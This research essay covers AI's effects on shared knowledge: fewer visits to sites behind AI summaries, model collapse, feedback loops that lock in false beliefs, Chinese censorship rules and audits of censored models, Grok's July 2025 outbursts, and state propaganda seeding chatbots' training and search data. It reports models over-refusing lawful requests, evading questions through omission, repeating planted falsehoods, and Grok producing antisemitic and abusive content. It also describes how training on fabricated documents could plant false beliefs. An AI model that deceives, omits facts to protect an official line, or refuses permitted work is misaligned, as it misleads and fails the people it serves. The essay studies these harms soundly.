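AI is already drawing visitors away from the sites it relies on. Americans click on results about half as often when Google shows an AI summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) acknowledges that this finding comes from observational data. Part of the gap may exist because Google shows summaries for questions that need little further reading.

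Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with an experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension that hid Google's summaries from a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary links per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't, so the summaries cut clicks by 38%. Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches, which means websites lost roughly one visit for every ten searches overall. Both groups searched equally often and were equally satisfied with the results.

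The measured effect on Wikipedia is smaller. Google made the summaries standard in the United States in May 2024 but not yet in most of Europe. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. By the end of 2024, search visits to the English articles had fallen about 5% relative to the others, or some 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and many searches showed no summary, so the loss on searches that did show one was probably larger.

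Commercial publishers depend more directly on visits, because advertising pays for much of their work. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey in which premium publishers' traffic from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 was a median of 10% lower than a year earlier. The survey had no comparison group, so AI may not account for the whole fall.

Fewer visits don't necessarily mean that people produce less knowledge. Stack Overflow provides more direct evidence, because its users write the content. Kallel and El Louadi describe a 2024 study that found the number of new questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. They note that programmers may still be working through the same problems in private chats or company wikis. That would preserve the knowledge,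 but other programmers couldn't find it. If the site had already answered most of the missing questions, little was lost.

The evidence on Wikipedia's content is weaker. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research showing that after ChatGPT's release, articles resembling its answers lost more readers than other articles did. The evidence that people also edited those articles less is not as clear. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite a study in which Reddit communities received more comments, from more people, once Google's AI summaries began featuring them. Google often links to Reddit in these summaries, so AI can bring contributors to a site as well as keep them away.

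### Training on AI-written text

If people publish less, a larger share of new text will come from AI, and later AI systems will learn from it. Kallel and El Louadi recount an experiment in which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on text produced by the previous one. Rare material disappeared first, and the output eventually degenerated, a process the researchers called model collapse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation of one small model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

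Random sampling alone can cause the first losses. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and the next model learns from 1,000 documents drawn at random. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Once one generation has missed the disease, later ones can't recover it from that generation's text.

Developers can instead keep older human text in the training data, which later research found prevents collapse under some conditions. In a review of such work, Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI-written text can make training more efficient when it rephrases real documents, but that training only on AI-written text can make models worse. Models can also learn something new from AI output that a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs. The early experiments are therefore a poor forecast of what will happen to leading models, but they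 show why developers need text that AI didn't write.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) found that a model's answers also degrade when it retrieves web pages it wrote itself. AI-written text is becoming harder to recognise. Detection software would catch some of these pages, but someone might ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then write an article about them in their own words. The software would accept the article, although its substance came from the model. Writers have long copied from Google's top results in a similar way, but AI makes it far easier.

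Copying has a more general drawback, known as Rogers' paradox. It is easier than learning something firsthand, but copied knowledge goes out of date, so a population that can copy may end up no better off than one that can't. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which the paradox also held for people who learned from AI. It disappeared when people could notice that an AI answer had failed and then work out the answer themselves. This is realistic for a programmer, whose code still crashes if the answer was wrong, but a resident who gets the wrong lead level from a chatbot sees no such failure.

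### Loops between users and models

AI could also confirm people's mistakes by learning from what they tell it. Suppose a resident tells a chatbot that the local water seems fine, and the developer trains the next version partly on such conversations. The new version then tells the resident that the water is fine. The resident takes this as independent confirmation and repeats it with more confidence, even though nobody has tested the water again. The developer then trains on that too.

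Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, show mathematically how this can fix a false belief in place. With *N* participants, one of which is the AI, everyone settles on a wrong belief if

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

Here *λ*₁ is the weight the AI gives each user's stated belief, and *λ*₂ is the weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means the other's belief counts as much as one's own. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. This happens even though every user keeps making new, unbiased measurements, because the repeated opinions accumulate faster than the new evidence.

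The result depends on the weights staying the same as the number of users grows. If the AI averages its 100 users, giving each a weight of 1/100, the left side of the condition is *λ*₂. Beliefs then lock in only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each member of a large group less weight. The danger is therefore greatest when a developer treats millions of users' opinions as millions of independent pieces of evidence.

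The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents playing people. The agents repeatedly consulted an AI "authority", which had formed its views from theirs. On all four topics, the agents converged near one extreme. But the topics were largely matters of opinion, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, so the simulation is better evidence of convergence than of error. Real people may also be harder to sway than a small language model playing a person.

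Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT. By their main measure, the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less varied after each of three updates to the model. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and aren't sure what caused the drops. People may have used the new versions for different tasks.

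They suggest that science could narrow in the same way if authors and reviewers both rely on AI that favours certain ideas, but they didn't measure this. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that the effect could also reach politics, because the subjects that AI mentions in its answers influence which ones the public thinks are important.

### What AI adds to shared knowledge

The main reply to these arguments is that AI also produces knowledge and helps people share it. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are general knowledge that anyone can use, and computers have checked many of them. In an extension of their collapse model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that if AI steadily adds general knowledge, the total can no longer fall to zero. More accurate personal advice still lowers the total in this model by reducing human effort, unless AI-generated knowledge can fully replace what people would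 have found.

AI could also help people combine what they learn. Each household in the town may have too little evidence to blame the solder, but an AI system that compared test results from a thousand homes could spot the pattern in minutes. In the collapse model, pooling knowledge better always makes people better off and collapse less likely. Kallel and El Louadi also prefer this remedy, and think that deliberately making AI less accurate is politically unrealistic.

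Better pooling has to keep up with the loss of effort, however. In another extension, pooling improves as the AI's advice does, at a rate *η*. Once the advice is very accurate, people's total contribution to general knowledge changes roughly in proportion to

*e*^((*η* − *ε*/2) × accuracy)

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. General knowledge survives if *η* is greater than *ε*/2. When *ε* is 1, each further unit of accuracy cuts effort by about 40%, so pooling has to become about 1.6 times as effective to compensate. When *ε* is 5, it has to become about twelve times as effective. Nobody has measured *η* either.

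People may also put the effort they save to good use. Kallel and El Louadi cite studies in which AI helped customer-support staff and professional writers work faster. If these workers spend the extra time on harder problems and publish what they find, shared knowledge could grow. Kallel and El Louadi say that evidence that this happens widely would refute the model's central mechanism, but the existing studies measured only how well people did their own jobs.

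Faster checking would also help, since people are more likely to catch a wrong answer if an AI system can trace a claim to its origin in seconds. But this works only if somebody recorded the facts. If a water utility loses its funding and stops taking samples, AI can't work out this week's lead level from old reports.

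## Can a state build a capable AI that keeps to the official line?

A government that wants to hide a town's lead problem can stop the water utility from taking samples, but then it won't know the lead level either. It could instead allow the testing and control what chatbots tell people about the results. China was among the first countries to regulate generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), and its rules show what this kind of control involves.

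### What Chinese law requires

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not AI that companies and researchers build or use without offering it to the public there. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and to make answers more accurate. It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as "fake and harmful information". The measures contain no rule for cases where an accurate answer would harm the nation's image.

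A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with its service and report them. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithms with the regulator. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes this as government approval before release. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The authorities can use "technical measures" against foreign services that don't comply.

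The detailed tests are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and Baidu were among the organisations that drafted it. It lists 31 risks, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to age discrimination and copyright infringement. Before collecting text from a website or other source, a developer must check a sample, and if more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer must leave out the whole source. The finished model then faces three tests:

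| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers |
| Model refuses forbidden questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Model answers permitted questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% mark is one of the standard's main requirements. The other numbers come from an appendix of reference methods. Under these methods, developers are also supposed to update the questions every month and a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords every week.

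A developer can't pass the third test with a model that refuses to discuss China at all. The test's questions must cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so the model has to be able to discuss them acceptably.

The first test applies to the model's raw output and allows 100 failures in 1,000 questions. A provider can add filters that catch many of these failures before users see them. If the filters catch nine in ten, forbidden content reaches users on about 1% of the test questions. Training and filters therefore both help enforce the official line, but someone who downloads the model without the filters gets only the restrictions from training.

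The introduction to the English translation notes that it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the strictest parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, banned developers from training on information that China blocks. The 2025 requirements for training data don't repeat that ban. Perhaps developers found that they needed foreign text, but neither document gives a reason.

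Enforcement has also tightened in other ways. Pan and Xu report that during a campaign by the internet regulator from April to July 2025, the AI company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive material. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a later campaign against fabricated news, impersonation and material harmful to children. During that campaign, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), ByteDance (which makes Doubao) and other companies tightened their review of their chatbots' training text and answers.

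China has also extended its rules to AI companions. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that rules for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional contact took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

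### What Chinese models refuse and what they get wrong

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media.

When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of them, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Pan and Xu also counted answers as completely inaccurate if they left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist the authorities arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers failed this test, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they checked. BaiChuan's rate was only about 8%, so it mostly kept to the official line by refusing to answer.

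The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question. One model replied that there was no official information in China that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Others avoided the question. When asked about internet censorship, one model wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" but didn't mention that it blocks foreign sites. Others were made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

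Pan and Xu don't give a separate rate for omissions. Their measure also misses answers that include the key fact but leave out other important ones, so it probably understates how much the models omit. Even with refusals excluded, the Chinese models' answers were shorter on average.

Weaker technology can't explain most of the gap between Chinese and American models, because the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Censored training text can't fully explain it either. If it did, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Of the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least often, and it was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect. That fits with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM was also developed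 at a university, and Pan and Xu say their study can't establish the cause.

Most of these models date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer ones, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. The researchers asked the models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, not for facts, and changed only the place names and the word for the government between versions of each request. The four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

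Four American models in the same test refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, so a small part of the Chinese models' pattern may have a cause other than Chinese law. An American developer might worry that an answer could get a user in China arrested.

The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising people. They refused 54% of requests to organise support for the government, but only 24% of requests to express support for it. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly left up much criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. The models are less selective than those censors. They refused 42% of requests to write criticism that involved no organising, although three of the four models, when asked, correctly classified such requests 95% of the time. Companies may make their models refuse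 too much because regulators punish them for allowing forbidden content but seldom for blocking harmless content, though the study can't test that explanation.

When the models avoided a request in English, they nearly always refused openly. In Chinese they were more often evasive, for example sending the user to official channels or hedging so heavily that the answer was little help. Evasive answers made up 23% of responses to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. An auditor who works in English and counts only open refusals would therefore miss much of what Chinese users experience.

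### The company's service and the downloaded model

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so people can run them without the developer's filters, which removes some of the censorship. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested how well models answer questions about company reports. The developer's own service for Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of the test's requests, but another company's service for the model answered all 20. Eight of them were about the distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by China's leader, Xi Jinping.

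*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference in DeepSeek-R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, its answers differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. On other subjects, the two versions were almost indistinguishable.

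But some censorship is in the model's parameters and remains when the model is downloaded. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues in which the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 appeared in several languages and passed to smaller models trained on R1's answers. A filter on DeepSeek's website couldn't cause that. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that downloaded Qwen3 models often gave false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China. One smaller model derived from R1, built on Meta's Llama, gave false answers much less often than R1. Casademunt and colleagues think Llama's uncensored training may be the reason.

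These findings are not fully consistent, since Amazon's copy of R1 should have the same censored parameters as any other. The studies used different questions and perhaps different releases. Still, they indicate that a result for one version of a model may not hold for another. The consumer apps can be stricter still. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw some chatbots close a conversation after a sensitive question and delete it from the user's history.

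### Why a false story is hard to keep consistent

Censoring an answer is easier than getting a model to hold a false belief. Suppose the government wants a chatbot to say that the town council met on a Tuesday when it met on a Monday. Almost nothing else depends on the day, so the false date will rarely conflict with other answers. But if the government wants it to say that the town's water has never contained lead, that claim conflicts with children's blood tests, plumbers' records, the budget for new pipes and sales of water filters. A user can ask about any of these without mentioning the official claim.

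If a model keeps to the false story on 95% of related questions, and its slips are independent, then

chance of no contradiction in *n* questions = 0.95ⁿ

If a model has a 95% chance of keeping to the official line on each question, independently of the others, the chance that it does so on every question is 86% for three questions, 36% for 20, and less than 1% for 100. Few users will ask 20 questions about lead, but thousands of users together will ask far more than 100. China's tests mark each answer separately, so a model can pass them while contradicting itself from one conversation to the next.

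Qwen3 shows this weakness. Casademunt and colleagues found that it sometimes answered correctly on subjects where it usually answered falsely, so training had suppressed the facts without removing them. When prompted to classify its own answers as true or false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Several methods made its answers more truthful, including further training on examples of honesty unrelated to China, but none removed every falsehood. The researchers chose questions that produced many false answers, so their results don't show how often Qwen3 is wrong about China in general.

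Those facts survived, which also suggests that training text is difficult to filter. Under the 2024 requirements, developers already had to exclude sources with more than 5% forbidden material and filter the rest. Qwen3, released in 2025, still learned how people commemorate the Tiananmen protests. An event that millions of people have written about comes up in novels, foreign newspapers, biographies and court records, and a keyword filter will miss some of those mentions.

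A developer could instead try to replace the facts. It could have an AI write thousands of documents, such as news reports, textbook pages and clinic records, that all treat the false claim as true, and then train the model on them. Zuckerman's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* reports that large amounts of slanted text do affect a model's answers, and that even some American models have picked up views from Chinese state media.

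Training a model on false documents should work best for isolated claims. A few hundred documents might be enough to make a model give the wrong day for a council meeting, because little else in the training text would contradict them. To hide lead contamination, the false documents would have to cover medicine, plumbing and public finance and agree with one another, while millions of real documents on those subjects contradicted them. The model might repeat the official claim when asked directly, but give the true explanation when a parent described a sick child. The developer could fix that by also falsifying what the model learns about lead poisoning, but then it would give worse medical advice everywhere.

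Refusals and omissions avoid this problem, because a model that says nothing about the lead doesn't have to keep its account consistent. A refusal shows the user that the subject is sensitive, but an omission is harder to notice, and every sentence in the answer can be true. Omission is probably the most practical way to protect an official line, which may be why evasive answers are so common in Chinese.

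A party that often changes its line has another reason to prefer filters. When a minister is disgraced, the party can add the minister's name to a keyword list the same afternoon, but it can't quickly retrain a model that has learned from years of text praising the minister.

### What happened when Musk tried to change Grok

Elon Musk's attempts to change Grok's politics are a test of how much an owner can do without a state's powers. In July 2025, Grok's instructions encouraged it to be politically incorrect and told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". According to The Argument, Grok praised Hitler, endorsed a second Holocaust and wrote graphic rape stories about particular users before xAI reversed many of the changes.

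The instructions hadn't asked for any of that. They described a general attitude, and the model had to infer what someone with that attitude would write. Its training text presumably included writing by many people who distrusted the media and boasted of being politically incorrect, some of them antisemites. Chinese developers give their models a much narrower task. They list forbidden subjects, write test questions about each one and retrain the model until it passes.

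Later measurements suggest that Grok's politics moved only part of the way to the right. The Argument cites one analysis in which Grok 4 still leaned left, slightly more than Claude. A New York Times analysis found that Grok had moved right on government and the economy but still leaned left on social questions. Burn-Murdoch's simulation put it on the centre-right. These analyses used different questions, so they can't show exactly how far Grok moved or when. Grok also continued to contradict Musk on particular facts, as it did over the killing of Renee Good.

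The Argument predicts that retraining will always be difficult because models learn from a large body of mostly English-language, liberal writing, but accepts that a sustained effort costing a few hundred million dollars might succeed. Changing a model's general outlook may be that difficult, but the Chinese audits show that changing its answers on particular subjects isn't. For example, in Piper's test DeepSeek mostly shared the American models' liberal values but tended to discourage protest when answering in Chinese.

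Musk also worked under constraints that a ruling party wouldn't have. Grok posted its answers in public, where anyone could see the failure within hours, and users could switch to a competitor. A state that owned the only chatbot in the country could tolerate strange answers for longer, and might have more time to correct them. The US government has so far focused on the AI that federal agencies use, through a 2025 executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", while China's rules apply to every chatbot the public can use.

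### Whether censorship makes a model worse at other things

Vox suggests that bias in one area tends to make a model less useful in others. If it always did, authoritarian states would have to choose between a capable AI and one that keeps to the official line, and enforcing that line would put them at a disadvantage against freer countries.

Chinese models are strong evidence against any general rule that a censored AI can't be capable. According to Pan and Xu, DeepSeek-R1 matched the most advanced American models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost, and a DeepSeek model refused more than a third of their political questions. Casademunt and colleagues count R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 among the most capable open-weight models and found that both were censored. An older ChinaTalk analysis, *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, concluded that censorship restricted what Chinese models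 would say without ruining their answers to open-ended questions.

The refusals are rare in ordinary work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* recorded 18 lasting refusals (0.08%) in 23,736 attempts by eight Chinese models to answer questions about company reports. Including the 20 that Kimi produced only on its maker's service would raise the rate to about 0.16%.

That is far below what China's own test would allow. Suppose one question in a thousand is forbidden, and a model barely passes the test by refusing 95% of forbidden questions and 5% of permitted ones. Out of 100,000 questions, it would refuse 95 forbidden ones and 4,995 permitted ones, so about 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. Nobody would pay for such a model. Developers can do much better because most real questions, unlike those in the test, have nothing to do with politics.

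The mistakes that remain are hard to predict. All three DeepSeek models in the financial test refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai. Mentions of the Hong Kong protests caused refusals even in reports by foreign companies. Six of Kimi's refusals concerned Nintendo, whose report contained nothing political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. An analyst who gets a refusal can use another model, but a company that has an AI system process thousands of reports overnight may not notice which ones are missing.

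These results still don't show how much the restrictions weaken a model overall. A model might reason slightly worse about Chinese banks because its training data left out critical reporting on them, and that is harder to measure than a refusal. The 5% rule could cause this kind of loss. If 6% of the articles in a newspaper's archive are forbidden, the developer has to discard the other 94% too, including the sport, science and business pages. Comparing Chinese and American models can't isolate the effect, because their developers also have different chips, money and data. A fair test would train the same model twice, with and without the political restrictions, and compare the two on unrestricted topics, but none of these studies did that.

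How much capability a model loses by keeping to the official line probably depends on how much of the world that line contradicts. Mathematics, programming and most of chemistry don't depend on what happened in Tiananmen Square, so a model can be evasive about the protests and still write excellent software. Economic statistics, modern history and law are more exposed, because a state that hides a recession also has to hide or explain its effects. A doctrine such as young-Earth creationism would do even more damage, because it contradicts geology, biology and physics. A model that consistently applied it would be of little use to an oil company looking for places to drill. Shulman's imagined assistant avoids this problem by reasoning normally about everything except its owner's faith, and Qwen3 does something similar when it suppresses facts that it can still use to judge its own answers.

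A state without leading AI companies, such as Iran or North Korea, could build on this work by downloading a capable Chinese model and retraining it to avoid a different list of subjects, rather than training one from scratch. The model would come with most of its abilities intact, but also with knowledge of the facts its new owners wanted to hide, which they would have the same trouble removing.

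## Does one state's control of information change AI answers elsewhere?

An American developer doesn't have to obey China's censors, but it trains its models partly on Chinese text, and China's government influences what that text contains. A state can also plant stories where foreign chatbots will find them, and its laws may make foreign models less likely to criticise it. Researchers have found signs of all three effects, though some are much larger than others.

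### State media in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They compared its Chinese documents with about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia.

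The share was higher among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, where between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the name. Only 12% of all the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The text had mostly spread elsewhere, so a developer who blocked all of those government and news sites would still keep about 88% of the matching documents.

Companies don't publish the training data for their commercial models, so the researchers tested indirectly whether it included state media phrases. They gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media and checked whether the models could finish them. The models finished between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as high a share as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text, so the state media phrases were probably in their training data.

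Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight Meta model trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects had a weaker effect. The original model had called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democratic country. This is the most direct evidence that state-controlled text changes a model's answers. The effect may be smaller in a commercial model, because its training data includes the same articles among trillions of other words.

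The researchers then asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, without knowing which answer came from which prompt. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose that answer about half the time.

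The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, the less free the press was, the more commercial models tended to favour the government when answering in that language rather than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the comparison with newer models and 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 is the strongest possible negative correlation. The newer models also completed far more of the state's phrases.

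State influence through training text is the better explanation of the whole pattern, although no one can retrain ChatGPT without the state's articles to check. The other explanation is that people who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English do. This would account for why random Chinese web text also made Llama's answers somewhat more favourable, but not for why scripted articles had a stronger effect than unscripted ones on the same subjects. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that the causes are hard to separate because a developer's region affects its training text, its choice of languages and its moderation rules all at once.

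An answer can favour a government without being false. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a NewsGuard audit, comes closer to measuring accuracy. It tested 11 AI tools on ten false claims that favoured China, and the tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. But with only ten claims, a single claim that every tool repeated in Mandarin and rejected in English would produce a 10-point gap.

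### Why deleting can work better than publishing

A state that controls its own press can remove other people's text as well as adding its own. Both raise the official share of what a model reads:

official share = official documents / (official documents + independent documents)

Suppose the web holds 20 official documents and 80 independent ones about lead in a town's water, so the official share is 20%. If the government deletes 75 of the independent documents, the official share rises to 80%. To reach 80% by publishing instead, it would have to add 300 official documents.

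*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of one model's training text, partly because official European lists of restricted websites would not catch all of it. But filtering can't supply what people were afraid to write. Since Russia's 2023 restrictions on what it calls LGBT propaganda, Russian text on LGBT topics has been more likely to express the state's view, even when private citizens wrote it.

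Abroad, a government usually can't delete anything, so it has to publish more than everybody else or find subjects that few others have covered.

### Planting stories for chatbots to find

Russia's supporters have tried to publish on that scale. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites with at least 150 domains in 46 languages. It publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year, according to research cited by The Daily Declaration (2025). *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit, also by NewsGuard, used 15 claims.

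The stories can also reach chatbots through web search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in NewsGuard's tests twice as often as a year earlier. During that year, developers gave the chatbots web access and had them answer more of the questions they used to decline.

Greene and Shapiro (2026) found far less repetition in a much larger study, which they describe in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. Their software wrote 6,000 questions based on Kremlin propaganda and on ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with the Kremlin's narratives, and the rate was lower for questions based on ordinary news. More than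 half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

| Audit | Questions about | Models | Answers that served the propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | 10 | 33% |
| Nilsson-Julien, reporting on Demos, 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet | 5 | 16.6% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Kremlin propaganda and Ukraine news, 6,000 questions | 5 | Under 10% |

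The middle row comes from the British think tank Demos. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Demos tested AI models on claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late head of the Wagner mercenary force. One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of answers. In another 31%, they discussed the subject without telling the user about the source. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT.

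Greene and Shapiro mainly blame the small size of earlier audits for their high figures. Size does matter. If the 15 claims were a random sample, and all ten chatbots gave the same verdict on each claim, the 95% margin of error on NewsGuard's figure would be

1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 15) ≈ 24 percentage points

The true rate could then be anywhere from 9% to 57%. Chatbots don't always agree, so the real margin is narrower, but still wide. With 6,000 questions and a rate of 10%, the same formula gives a margin of less than one percentage point.

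But a small random sample is about as likely to give too low a figure as too high a one, so size alone can't explain why the earlier figure was so much higher. The choice of questions probably explains more. NewsGuard's analysts pick claims from a database of known falsehoods, as Lawfare describes, so every question concerns a false story that somebody is already spreading. Few people ask about such stories. Suppose chatbots repeat planted stories 33% of the time and give pro-Kremlin answers to 1% of other questions about Ukraine. If one question in 200 concerns a planted story, the overall rate is

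0.005 × 33% + 0.995 × 1% ≈ 1.2%

An audit of planted stories would report 33%, and an audit of typical questions about 1%, for the same chatbots.

This doesn't explain everything, because Greene and Shapiro's rate was low even on the propaganda. Results also vary by subject. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that chatbots cited Russian state sources twice as often when asked about peace talks as when asked about Ukrainian refugees. Riddle reports that a European study, which put each question to the models four times, found that they relied more on pro-Kremlin sites when other sources had said little. Thousands of articles answer a familiar Kremlin argument about the war, but there may be none that answer a new story about a particular official. The models also changed between 2025 and 2026, and the audits counted different things. A fair comparison would put both sets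 of questions to the same models on the same day.

The lower figure is better evidence of what most users see, while NewsGuard's shows what can happen when someone asks about a fresh hoax. When NPR and NewsGuard tested false stories, chatbots and search engines pointed users to state-aligned sites at largely similar rates, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Counting false claims can miss a slant. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) found that models that look neutral on ordinary tests may consistently favour one side of the war in how they frame events or which place names they use.

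### Refusing to criticise some rulers

A model can also refuse a request because of a foreign law. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It sent its requests in English from an Australian internet address and used computers mostly in the United States. In one part of the test, it asked the models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments.

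The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that AI models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about permissive ones. Five of the ten countries in the test enforce laws against criticising the authorities, according to the Board's *An Export We Don't Want*: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. ABC News reports that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against Xi Jinping, Thailand's king or Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against Thailand's king and cited the Thai law against insulting him.

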